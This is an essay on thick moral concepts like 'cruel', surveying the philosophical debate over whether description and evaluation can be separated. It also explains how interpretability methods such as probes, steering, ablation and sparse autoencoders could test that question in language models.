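# Thick Moral Concepts in Trained Networks: Can Evaluation Be Separated from Description?

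## What are thick concepts, and how can one look for them inside a network?

In moral philosophy, thick concepts, such as *cruel*, *generous* and *rude*, seem both to describe a thing in some detail and to evaluate it. Thin concepts, such as *good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong*, evaluate with little or no description. Someone who calls a gift generous praises it and implies that the giver parted with something of her own, while someone who calls it good praises it without saying why.

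Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, illustrates the contrast with an imaginary woman called Maddy. A listener who hears that Maddy is bad learns little more than that the speaker disapproves of her, since people can be bad in many ways. If the speaker calls her wicked instead, the listener still learns of the disapproval and can also begin to guess how Maddy treats people. The descriptive part of some thick concepts is fairly easy to state. A rude act, for example, is roughly one that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. *Cruel* is harder to describe because it is somehow connected with suffering, but a dentist can cause suffering without being cruel, and a remark can be cruel even if the victim never hears it.

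Thick concepts also occur outside ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives *shrewd*, *imprudent*, *open-minded*, *gullible*, *banal* and *gracious* as examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes *murder*, which seems to express condemnation, whereas *killing* only describes the act.

Philosophers also distinguish concepts from words. A concept is, roughly, what a word means, so one word can express two concepts ("bank" can mean a place that holds money or the side of a river) and several words can express one. Kirchin's example of the second case is bare approval, for which English speakers use "good", "fine", "great" and a good deal of slang. The distinction matters for work on language models because experimenters give the model words, and whether anything inside it counts as a concept is a further question.

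The term "thick concept" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples included treachery, brutality, courage and gratitude, which "seem to express a union of fact and value". He called their application "world-guided", because the facts determine whether a man was a coward, and "action-guiding", because people often have a reason not to do something cowardly.

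Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Geertz had borrowed it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and he retells Ryle's story of two boys whose right eyelids contract in the same way. One boy has a twitch and the other is winking at a fellow conspirator. A thin description of either boy includes only the eyelid's movement. A thick description of the second boy also includes his intention, the friend he is signalling to and the code they share. It need not include a view on whether winking is good, and in this respect Ryle and Geertz meant less by "thick" than Williams did.

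The distinction between thin and thick concepts is older than the names. The philosopher R. M. Hare separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in *The Language of Morals* (1952), and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he later matched the two groups to thin and thick terms. Kirchin notes that the phrase "thin concept" never appears in Williams's 1985 book, which uses "the most abstract concepts" instead.

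Philosophers disagree about how sharply thick concepts differ from thin ones. In *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon (2003) follows Samuel Scheffler in pointing out that moral theorists constantly use concepts with considerable empirical content, such as well-being, consent and the right to privacy. He concludes that thick and thin concepts differ in empirical content only by degree, if at all. On the reading he prefers, *right* and *wrong* are thin because the ethical ideas in them are abstract, while *coward* and *betrayal* reflect the character of particular social worlds.

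The dispute that matters most here is about how description and evaluation are related in a thick concept. Calling an act *selfish* normally implies that it is bad in some way, but not every bad act is selfish. A man who burns down a neighbour's barn to avenge his brother has done wrong, perhaps without putting himself first. For an act to be selfish, the agent must also have given her own interests a certain priority over other people's. The concept therefore seems to combine a description (she put herself first) with an evaluation (that was bad of her). Separability is the view that these are distinct components, which one can, at least in principle, separate. Inseparability is the view that *selfish* has a single content, both evaluative and descriptive, with no such parts. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could keep the description, remove the evaluation and still have a concept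 that picks out the same acts.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, for every entry in its vocabulary, how likely that entry is to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying such models from the inside, set out the steps. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is just a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components known as attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

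new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

The hidden state, also called the residual stream, is the vector that the network holds for a token after a given layer. The network predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token.

In the sentences "His hands were cold" and "His reply was cold", the token "cold" starts out with the same word vector. By a later layer the two hidden states differ, because the attention heads have brought in information from "hands" in one case and "reply" in the other. Whatever the network has computed about the unfriendliness of the reply is somewhere in the numbers that make up the second hidden state, but those numbers are not labelled.

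Researchers look for directions among a network's hidden states. A hidden state is a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, much as a town has a position on a two-dimensional map. How far north-east a town lies depends on both its latitude and its longitude. Similarly, a direction in the network's space is a vector that can combine many dimensions, and some property of the text is supposed to vary along it. The assumption that networks encode properties this way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

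The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. The researcher collects two sets of sentences, one with the property and one without it, runs them all through the model, and records the hidden state at one fixed layer and token position. She then averages the vectors within each set, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length one. In symbols, as in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), a paper on steering:

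r = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages, and the bars stand for length. To score a new sentence, she multiplies each number in its hidden state by the matching number in r and adds up the products.

Subtracting the averages isolates the intended property only if the two sets of sentences are alike on average in everything else. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the first tracking cruelty and the second tracking how much a sentence concerns animals. If the researcher happened to collect many stories about mistreated dogs, the cruel sentences might average (4, 5) and the kind ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives more weight to animals than to cruelty.

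Thick concepts make that condition very hard to meet. Sentences about cruel acts differ from sentences about generous acts both in what people do and in how bad it is, so a direction computed from these two sets mixes the description with the evaluation. Minimal pairs, phrases that differ in as little as possible, are one partial remedy. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses pairs whose two versions differ by one to three tokens, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Both versions involve a crying child, but the pair still doesn't separate the mockery from its badness.

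Researchers have built directions for concept words on a large scale, though for emotions rather than thick concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the team listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters feel each emotion. They then fed the stories back in and took the characteristic pattern of activity for each word as its direction. The procedure doesn't depend on the words naming emotions, so researchers could also run it on "cruel", "rude" and "stingy".

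### Reading and changing a hidden state

Besides subtracting averages to find a direction, researchers can read a property off a hidden state with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled hidden states, much as a spam filter is trained on emails that people have already marked. Earlier work trained a single probe to tell moral from neutral text, while *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses labelled moral text to train a separate probe for each of six moral "foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and so on). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the model.

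Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs and seeing how the output changes. If adding a "cruel" direction led the model to describe neutral acts as cruel, that would be evidence that the direction has some influence on the output and isn't merely correlated with it.

In ablation, the researcher removes a direction or a component from the network and checks what the model can no longer do. To remove a direction v of length one, the researcher replaces each hidden state h with h − (h · v)v, so that later layers receive a state with no component along v.

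Removing almost any direction disturbs a model a little, so a good experiment includes a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models switch between modes of response, used a random direction as its control. Removing it changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but the behaviour under study survived. Without this control, a reader might take any change in the text as evidence that the removed direction mattered.

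In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, copies a hidden state or the output of one component from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. Liga and colleagues used patching to find attention heads that shift a model's verdict, copying a head's output from the run on one half of a minimal pair into the run on the other.

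All these methods start from a property the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns without labels. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also draws this contrast with supervised probing. The autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, and each vector in the set is called a feature. The usual argument for the method is that networks encode more properties than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

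The autoencoder represents a hidden state using a few features from a large set, but it doesn't name them. Someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature and decide what it tracks, and may get it wrong. Liga and colleagues add that the method misses whatever part of the hidden state the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats features as candidates until an intervention has confirmed them.

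### Valence, evaluation and moral evaluation

"Good" and "bad" cover several things that experiments tend to conflate. One is valence, which is how positive or negative a word, a text or an internal state is. "It rained all through the funeral" is negative, though nobody in it has done anything wrong. "The burglar was delighted with his haul" is cheerful in tone but reports a theft. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) studied valence with patching and steering, so its results need not carry over to judgments of conduct.

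Evaluation judges a thing good or bad by some standard, which need not be moral, as when we call a knife, an argument or a mural bad. Moral evaluation applies moral standards, usually to people and what they do. Liga and colleagues built their experiment around this difference. They wrote moral pairs and pairs that differ in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. Five annotators, who did not know which kind was which, rated how moral each difference was on a scale from 0 to 3. The pairs that the researchers kept averaged 2.8 for the moral kind and 0.2 for the others. A third kind, which they call descriptive, differs in how good a thing or situation is, not in anyone's conduct. Most philosophers would call that difference evaluative too, so "descriptive" has a narrower sense here than in the debate about thick concepts.

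A probe that separates moral from neutral text may respond only to the subject matter, not to whether an act is good or bad. It would then classify a donation and a theft together.

Thick concepts occur in several kinds of evaluation. *Cruel* belongs mainly to morality, *rude* to etiquette, *gaudy* to aesthetics and *gullible* to the assessment of evidence, and applying any of them normally implies that the thing described is bad in some way. Finding a direction in a network for negative valence, or for moral content, is therefore not enough to identify anything specific to *cruel*.

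### Why put the question to a network?

Philosophers have argued about separability mostly by reflecting on how they themselves use the words and by imagining people who have not mastered them. A speaker can report how she uses "cruel", but nobody can remove the disapproval from her understanding of the word and see which acts she would then call cruel. Psychologists face a similar limit. Liga and colleagues note that psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether moral judgment is a separate domain or one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct.

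A language model learns a word like "cruel" mostly from many examples of its use, much as a child does, but without the child's body or company. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a reason to study such models, since they can be used to test whether moral structure can arise from exposure to language alone. Models also allow the experiment that the philosophers could only imagine, because researchers can record a model's hidden states, add to them or delete from them, and run the same sentence again. If a network applies "cruel" to new cases roughly as people do, its internal states must hold whatever that requires. Researchers can then look for a verdict of badness among those states and try to remove it while leaving the rest in place.

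## Can cruel be split into a description plus a verdict?

An experimenter who tries to remove the verdict from *cruel* and keep the description assumes that the verdict is a distinct part of the concept. Many twentieth-century philosophers assumed the same. *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009) lists Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore among them, and later C. L. Stevenson and R. M. Hare. More recent philosophers have challenged this assumption in two ways. Some argue that *cruel* is evaluative through and through and has no parts to separate. Others argue that the word only describes, and that speakers convey the verdict by using it.

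### A description with an attitude attached

Hare's account is the simplest. A thick word has a descriptive meaning, which picks out a kind of act, and a speaker who uses the word also condemns or commends acts for being of that kind. A first attempt at defining *cruel* might be "x causes deep suffering, and x is bad for doing so". The words "for doing so" matter because someone who calls an act cruel condemns it for the suffering it causes, and doesn't just say that it caused suffering and was bad.

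Hare also held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that a speaker who condemns one act because of certain features must, to be consistent, condemn every other act that has them. It follows that the description alone settles where the word applies. Some words do seem to work this way, such as Elstein and Hurka's example, the derogatory "Kraut". It means "German" with contempt added, so anyone who knows who is German knows whom a bigot would call a "Kraut".

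Hare thought that even "good" combines description with evaluation, and that thick words differ from it in which of the two speakers would sooner give up. If believers in unfettered markets began to use "selfish" as praise, listeners would still understand them, but if they applied it to people who give their money away, listeners would think they had the wrong word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare even imagined someone who found an act fun because it was cruel.

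Hilary Putnam thought that *cruel* could not be analysed as a description plus a verdict. Before anaesthesia every operation caused great pain, but surgeons were not normally cruel. A man who debauches a gifted young person to stop her developing her talent may be extremely cruel even if she never feels any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer the surgeon case by adding a motive, so that a cruel person causes great pain because she wants the pain for its own sake or is indifferent to it. The analysis needs some such clause anyway, since otherwise a falling rock could be cruel. The other case is harder for Hare, because the young person suffers a harm but not a pain, and "harm" already looks evaluative.

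Putnam's cases belong to a wider worry about Hare's view. People seem to use evaluations to decide what counts as cruel, whereas Hare holds that the description determines this and the evaluation follows. John McDowell's "disentangling argument", the best-known argument against separability, starts from this point. Most separabilists since Hare have therefore looked for analyses in which the evaluation helps determine where the word applies.

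### Letting the evaluation decide what counts

Simon Blackburn, like Hare, takes evaluation to be a matter of attitude, but he thinks the attitude can affect which things a word applies to. In his view there are no thick concepts, only descriptive words that speakers use to express an attitude, often through their tone of voice. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, discusses Blackburn's example of people who despise the fat and say "fat" with a sneer. They may decline to sneer at the tenor Luciano Pavarotti because he is so far from contemptible in other ways. In that case the sneering word doesn't apply to him, although the plain word does. "Cruel" would similarly be a word for causing suffering, said with disapproval. It wouldn't apply to a dentist who causes pain, because speakers don't disapprove of what she does.

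Roberts points out that this reply works only if no manageable set of principles covers the exceptions. If speakers could list, in purely descriptive terms, every circumstance in which they withhold the sneer, they could add that list to the description, and the longer description would apply to exactly the same people as the sneering word. Blackburn would then be back to Hare's view.

Blackburn wants the split mainly because moral criticism seems to need it. He imagines people who call grown women "cute" and admire them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. A critic wants to object that seeming childlike does not make a woman admirable. But if nobody could separate the description from the admiration, Blackburn argues, the admirers could answer that the critic had failed to grasp their concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply for inseparabilists. They can accept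 that whatever is cute in this sense has something to do with a childlike appearance, as long as the concept involves more than that, and still object that nothing of this sort makes admiration appropriate.

On Stephan Burton's account, a thick word means "good (or bad) in virtue of some particular instance of D", where D is a description. So an act is cruel if it is bad in virtue of some particular instance of causing suffering. Whether a given instance makes an act bad depends on further features and circumstances that aren't part of the word's meaning. A dentist and a torturer both cause suffering, but only the torturer's act is bad because of it. The description is a separate part of the concept, but knowing which acts cause suffering isn't enough to know which are cruel.

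Burton still has to say which further features count. If we can only pick them out by asking which ones make an act cruel, the analysis relies on the concept it was supposed to explain. It is also unclear what should replace D. A careless driver who breaks a cyclist's leg has done something bad because of the suffering it causes, but most people would call him negligent, not cruel. A separabilist can add desire or indifference to the description, and then more clauses as new cases turn up. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas similarly argue, against a relative of Burton's account, that it is far from clear what description could go into the analysis of *courageous*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies for the separabilists that they need only hold that the concept has parts, which our language may lack the words to state.

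Elstein and Hurka go further than Burton in showing what such a meaning could look like. They suggest that to call something distributively just is to say that it is good, and that it has some properties as a distribution that make any distribution with them good. This description is deliberately incomplete because the concept doesn't specify the properties, but it still rules out some uses. An act of helping a stranger can't be distributively just, since it isn't a distribution, and the generosity of the people who brought a distribution about can't make it just. The concept doesn't settle whether just distributions are equal or match people's merits, so an egalitarian and a believer in desert can disagree about whether the same concept applies to a case. On Hare's account they would have two concepts, one meaning "equal, and good for being so" and the other "proportioned to merit, and good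 for being so".

Dancy, an inseparabilist, had already objected to a similar proposal by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. He argued that any descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term, so he could not see how a term might have "not enough" to settle what it applies to. Elstein and Hurka agree that it is enough for some term, but not necessarily for the term in question. The description inside *distributively just* would on its own pick out all distributions. To pick out the just ones, we also need to know which properties make a distribution good.

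They think virtues and vices need something more, because the description itself contains an evaluation. The Spartans who stood at Thermopylae were courageous because they accepted harm for the sake of a good greater than the harm. A man who risks his life to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy, because the nickel isn't worth the risk. We can't tell which acts are courageous until we know which goals are good, and how good they are. The analysis therefore contains "good" twice, once for the act as a whole and once for its goal.

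*Cruel* fits the same pattern. It would mean roughly that an act is bad, that in it someone causes an evil out of desire for that evil or indifference to it, and that this makes any such act bad. This analysis can handle Putnam's second case. If a wasted talent is an evil, or the loss of a great good, the man who sets out to waste it is cruel. As one would expect, people who disagree about whether a wasted talent is an evil may also disagree about whether he is cruel. The evaluation embedded in the description also applies where nobody is cruel, since a talent lost to illness is a loss too.

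An inseparabilist might accept this analysis but deny that it explains anything. Perhaps we can tell that a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity only by first judging that sticking to it shows integrity. Elstein and Hurka allow that a judgment about a virtue can be evidence that something is good. But they think the goodness explains the virtue, so the stand at Thermopylae was courageous because Greece was worth saving. They also doubt that someone could know a goal is good in the ways that matter for courage and benevolence without knowing whether it is good in the way that matters for integrity. Their order of explanation seems right for ordinary cases of cruelty. Starving a prisoner is cruel partly because starving is bad for him, and it would be odd to say that starving is bad for him because inflicting it is cruel.

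Brent Kyle, also a separabilist, doubts that a thick concept must contain a phrase like "in virtue of". He notes that one predicate can express fuller contents in different contexts. "Chuck is ready" can mean that Chuck is ready to party or that he is ready for work. On Kyle's expansion view, thick concepts are thin ones filled out in this way. *Kind* is roughly good-to-someone-as-an-end, and *courageous* is roughly true-to-a-good-cause-despite-risk. Similarly, *cruel* might be bad-to-someone-as-an-end. That fits a torturer who enjoys his work, but not a jailer who merely doesn't care whether his prisoners eat.

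The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for *courageous*, since many reckless acts are also true to a good cause despite risk. Kyle offers these formulas only as approximations, so a counterexample to one doesn't refute his view. But he is then claiming that a correct formula exists without showing what it is.

### What separability leaves open

Separability doesn't require non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes or prescriptions rather than beliefs, though people often link the two because Hare and Blackburn are so prominent in this debate. Sidgwick and Moore thought that moral judgments express beliefs, and they still analysed thick concepts into thin ones plus description. On this kind of view, the parts of *cruel* could be the belief that someone inflicted an evil and the further belief that this was bad. Elstein and Hurka wrote their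 analyses so that both camps could use them, but they think non-cognitivists have to accept some split. Roberts is less sure, and thinks it depends on whether a non-cognitivist can explain how evaluations depend on the other facts without relying on general moral principles.

Separabilists say that *cruel* has an evaluative part, but this part need not be thin, so separability also doesn't require one to understand *bad* before *cruel*. Christine Tappolet's analyses follow Burton's form but replace *good* with concepts such as *admirable*, and she thinks that understanding *good* requires understanding more specific concepts such as *pleasant* and *admirable*. On her model, a cruel act might be contemptible, rather than simply bad, in virtue of a particular instance of causing suffering. The evaluative part could also be something like "bad in a way that has to do with manners", which might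 suit *rude*.

### Concepts without parts

Inseparabilists can agree that a cruel act always has something to do with suffering or harm, but they deny that anyone can get the concept *cruel* by adding something to this. Eklund (2011) makes the underlying point with *knowledge* in *What are Thick Concepts?*. If someone knows something, it is true, and this could hold as a matter of meaning even if no one can analyse knowledge into truth and other, simpler ingredients.

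Williams described thick concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding, and he rejected the idea that they are a factual element joined to an evaluative one. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society, homogeneous and not given to reflection, whose members use only thick concepts. They could know that an act was cruel, and have reason not to do it, without having any concept as general as *bad*. Williams thought that thin concepts come from stepping back and asking whether one's practices are good, which these people never do. If he is right, *bad* cannot be an ingredient of their concept of cruelty.

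Gibbard invented the thick concept *gopa* as an example. Suppose the members of a hypertraditional society praise an act by calling it gopa. An outsider who judges that the act isn't good contradicts them only if *gopa* implies *good*. Williams says that it doesn't. His opponents say that nobody could grasp a term of praise without grasping, however dimly, that it marks something as good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Williams rejects their view without arguing against it, so the story of the hypertraditional society illustrates his position more than it supports it.

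Using *tactful* as her example, Roberts argues that an inseparabilist must claim that the evaluation in the word is not thin at all. On this view, to call an act cruel is already to evaluate it, and that evaluation is not the claim that the act is bad in some way. Separabilists can accept weaker claims. Burton, Elstein and Hurka can agree that an outsider would have trouble applying *tactful*. A separabilist can even accept shapelessness, the thesis that tactful acts share no real similarity that one could state in non-evaluative terms. They could hold that a tactful act is good in virtue of some properties connected with other people's feelings, and that these properties follow no pattern.

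Separabilists can easily explain why *cruel* is evaluative, because they think it contains *bad*, which is itself evaluative. Roberts and her allies deny that *cruel* contains *bad*, so they need another explanation.

Dancy's answer is practical relevance. Water may matter a great deal to what someone should do, but we have to explain why, by mentioning that she is thirsty or stranded in a desert. Nobody needs an explanation of why it matters that an act would be cruel. A person who has the concept can tell where it applies and what sort of difference that makes, which may vary. Dancy thinks rudeness, for example, usually counts against an act, sometimes doesn't matter, and is sometimes what the situation calls for.

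Williams's own theory of reasons supports an objection to the claim that thick concepts have built-in practical relevance. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably connected with her motivations. If so, *courageous* has no more built-in relevance than *water*. Separabilists add that they can explain a thick concept's practical relevance by the thin concept it contains. Dancy can answer that such explanations must stop somewhere, and that people understand the relevance of *bad* even though it has no parts either.

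Roberts proposes in later work that a concept is evaluative because of the kind of property it ascribes. An evaluative property has an intrinsic link to human concerns, and many different features can give rise to it without any of them guaranteeing it. Cruelty fits this account well, since mocking someone, starving a dog and refusing to answer a letter can each be cruel, but none of them is cruel in every circumstance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, the property of believing that lying is wrong. This property has some link to human concerns, and various brain states might give rise to it without guaranteeing it, but saying that someone has this belief only describes her. Roberts could reply that this is the wrong sort of link to human concerns, but she would then need to explain what the right sort is.

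Kirchin argues that evaluation includes more than being for or against something, although both sides tend to equate the two. A reader who calls a novel macabre may intend neither praise nor blame. Kirchin thinks she is still evaluating it, because her use of the word draws on an understanding that includes the occasions when people do praise or condemn the macabre. A critic who sorts comedies into gentle and cruel ones, and likes both, would be a similar case. Kirchin concludes that if a thick concept can be evaluative without being for or against anything, it is hard to see what evaluative part a separabilist could extract from it.

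In a review of Kirchin's book, Kyle objects that an estate agent may list a house's vaulted ceilings with no opinion about them, knowing that some buyers will be pleased and others put off. Her description, too, draws on an understanding of other people's reactions, but she hasn't evaluated the house. Kirchin distinguishes evaluative concepts from others by how often, and how significantly, a community uses them to convey approval or disapproval. Kyle answers that "vaulted ceilings" would count as evaluative among house buyers by this test. He also thinks separabilists can explain neutral uses. Kirchin himself says that speakers sometimes use the thin concept *ought* neutrally, so a thick concept that contains *ought* could be used neutrally too. Kyle's reply seems stronger to me here, because neutral uses are a difficulty for the idea that evaluation is always for or against, but not specially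 for separability.

### Cruel as a way of being bad

Harcourt and Thomas offer inseparabilists a different model, which keeps the link between *cruel* and *bad* without making *bad* a part of *cruel*. Some concepts consist of a genus, or wider class, and a differentia, the feature that distinguishes one kind within that class. A square is a rectangle with equal sides, and someone can understand "with equal sides" without having thought about squares. Red can't be divided this way. Everything red is coloured, but the only feature that could be added to being coloured to give red is redness itself. Philosophers call red a determinate and coloured its determinable.

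On this model, *brutal* and *cruel* are determinates of *bad*, as red is a determinate of colour. Every cruel act is bad, and we can explain why cruelty matters in practice by saying that badness matters. But cruelty can't be split into badness and something else, just as red can't be split into colour and something else. The model therefore differs from every version of separability, and also from Roberts's view that calling an act cruel isn't a way of calling it bad.

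Olson (2013) doubts the comparison in his review of *Thick Concepts*, the collection in which Harcourt and Thomas set out the model. A supervisor can be too generous with her time for her generosity to be good, but nothing can be too red to be coloured. He also asks whether *selfish* is a determinate of *bad*, of *wrong* or of both, a question that arises for *cruel* too. Defenders can reply that a generous act is good in one respect and may still be bad overall. This helps with some cases, but less with the supervisor, whose fault seems to be how generous she is.

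Eklund's objection concerns words that express values some people reject. If *lewd* is a determinate of *bad*, every lewd thing is bad in some respect. A person who sees nothing bad in overt sexual display must conclude that nothing is lewd, which seems false because there are clear examples of lewd behaviour. Eklund raises this objection against Tappolet, who also uses the determinate model, and it applies equally to analyses of the form "bad in virtue of being D".

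### A verdict conveyed in use

Pekka Väyrynen draws a more radical lesson from such words. He thinks the overall verdict isn't part of a thick word's meaning. People who reject the idea that sexual restraint is admirable for its own sake avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". They are just as reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" or to begin a sentence with "If Isolde is chaste". But if "chaste" meant "sexually restrained, and good for that reason", they should be happy to deny that Isolde, or anyone else, is chaste. The word seems to convey approval even when the speaker hasn't said that it applies to anybody.

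Information that speakers take for granted often behaves like this. "I don't regret joining the party" and "Do you regret joining the party?" both suggest that the person joined. Väyrynen proposes that the evaluation in a thick word is likewise in the background. Someone who calls a show lewd is mainly saying that it fits the description, and she takes for granted that things of this kind tend to be bad in a certain way. Listeners expect the evaluation because people rarely use the word neutrally.

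*Cruel* would work in the same way. Its meaning would include, roughly, that someone inflicted suffering or some other evil out of desire or indifference, and speakers would add that the act was bad for that reason. Väyrynen allows evaluation within the description, so the meaning could still include the word "evil" and leave out only the verdict on the act as a whole. If he is right, the verdict is easy to separate from *cruel* in principle, but philosophers have been mistaken to look for it in the word's meaning.

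*Cruel* fits his argument less easily than *chaste* does, since hardly anyone objects to the values it expresses. The argument assumes that the two words work alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this assumption with the remark that almost any thick word is in principle open to such an objection. Someone could come to think there is nothing bad about cruelty, and would then presumably avoid the word even in questions and denials.

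Kyle, in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, defends the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. Saying that somebody isn't happy often suggests that she is unhappy, without strictly implying it. Similarly, "Isolde isn't chaste" may suggest that she is unchaste, which no one who rejects the concept wants to suggest. The question and the conditional both suggest that she might be chaste, which someone who thinks that nothing is chaste doesn't believe. Kyle can thus account for each sentence, but he needs two explanations where Väyrynen has one.

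Eklund agrees with Väyrynen that *lewd* applies to things, but he doesn't conclude that the evaluation lies outside the word's meaning. If a community applied *athletic* to the same people we do, but as a criticism, they would seem to mean the same thing by it as we do. If they instead used *good* to condemn the things we call good, they would seem to mean something different. Eklund judges that *lewd* is more like *good*, because changing either its evaluative use or the things it applies to would change its meaning. He suggests that a word's meaning may commit its users to a false claim. *Chaste* could then carry the claim that sexual restraint is good, and still be true of people whose restraint has nothing good about it.

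Eklund also argues against views like Väyrynen's on the grounds that thin words may behave the same way. If some people came to find "good" objectionable, and avoided it in questions and denials, the reasoning that removes the verdict from "chaste" would also remove it from "good". Someone could accept this result, but then thick concepts would have nothing special about them for the view to explain. Whether speakers can call an act cruel and then take back the verdict is partly an empirical question, and the answer bears directly on the choice between Väyrynen and his critics.

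### What each account puts into cruel

| Account | What *cruel* contains | Is the verdict a separate part? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | A description that settles which acts are cruel, plus condemnation | Yes |
| Blackburn | A description only; speakers add disapproval, which affects where they apply the word | It is separate, and outside the concept |
| Burton | Badness in virtue of some particular instance of causing suffering | Yes |
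| Elstein and Hurka | Badness, plus causing an evil from desire or indifference | Yes, and the description contains a second evaluation |
| Kyle | *Bad*, filled out with something like "to someone, as an end" | Yes, but not alongside a matching description |
| Williams | One concept that depends on the facts and gives reasons for acting | No, and users may lack the concept *bad* |
| Dancy | One concept whose application matters to what one should do | No |
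| Kirchin | One evaluative concept that need not be for or against anything | No |
| Roberts | One concept that evaluates without thin evaluation | No |
| Harcourt and Thomas | A specific way of being bad, as red is a way of being coloured | No, though every cruel act is bad |
| Väyrynen | A description, perhaps including "evil" | The verdict is in the use, not in the meaning |

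## Could a learner apply cruel correctly without sharing the evaluation?

If *cruel* is a description with a verdict added, someone could presumably learn the description alone. She would sort acts into cruel and not cruel as accurately as other people do, without disapproving of cruelty and perhaps without seeing what they have against it. The disentangling argument, which goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell, is meant to rule out such a person.

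### McDowell's outsider

McDowell imagines a fairly close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share its outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with *lewd*. The outsider can't adopt, even in imagination, a sexual morality that condemns overt display. She can follow the insiders around and write down everything they call lewd, but she could probably never predict whether they would apply the word to something new.

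Applied to *cruel*, the argument runs as follows:

1. If *cruel* consists of a verdict plus a non-evaluative description that fits all and only the cruel acts, then someone could learn which acts are cruel without understanding the verdict.
2. Nobody could learn which acts are cruel without understanding the verdict.
3. So *cruel* doesn't consist of a verdict plus a description of that kind.

The first premise is hard to deny, because the outsider could use such a description as a checklist. The second rests mostly on examples, and Väyrynen quotes several in *Shapelessness in Context*. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. She thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Kirchin imagines a young child who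 desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, or it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, though sharing might still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. An outsider who had concluded from the first case that withholding chocolate is cruel would misapply the word in the second.

These cases show that short descriptions fail. They don't show that every description would, and the premise needs the stronger claim.

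A historian can learn to predict whom a Victorian clergyman would have called unchaste without thinking that chastity is admirable. She understands his evaluation but doesn't share it. So if "sharing the evaluation" means agreeing with it, a learner can probably apply the concept correctly without sharing it. McDowell's argument is more interesting when applied to an outsider who lacks even the historian's understanding.

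### The missing assumption

Even if the argument succeeds, it refutes separability only if every separabilist thinks there is a non-evaluative description that fits exactly the cruel acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption Descriptive Equivalence. Hare accepts it, so the argument applies to him. Burton does not accept it, because his description, "causes suffering", also fits the dentist. He can therefore agree that the outsider fails and attribute her failure to the part of the concept she is missing.

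Roberts argues that analyses like Elstein and Hurka's also escape the argument, for another reason. Their account of *distributively just* leaves open which properties make a distribution good, so a non-evaluative description that fits all and only the just distributions may exist without being part of the word's meaning. An outsider could in principle find it, but very probably wouldn't, because the properties are too hard to detect for someone who isn't already looking for what is good about a distribution. A separabilist of this kind accepts a weaker version of the second premise, that outsiders will almost certainly fail.

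The second premise is a stronger claim than it first appears, because a description might pick out cruel acts without being part of the meaning of "cruel". People used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing that water is H₂O. Perhaps all cruel acts likewise share some non-evaluative feature that no speaker has in mind and that only research could uncover. An outsider who discovered it could predict how insiders use the word, so anyone who says she could never succeed must deny that such a feature exists.

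### Shapelessness

The argument's real conclusion is therefore shapelessness, the claim that cruel acts share no real similarity that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. If that is true, the outsider fails because there is no such similarity for her to find. Cruel acts would still have their cruelty in common.

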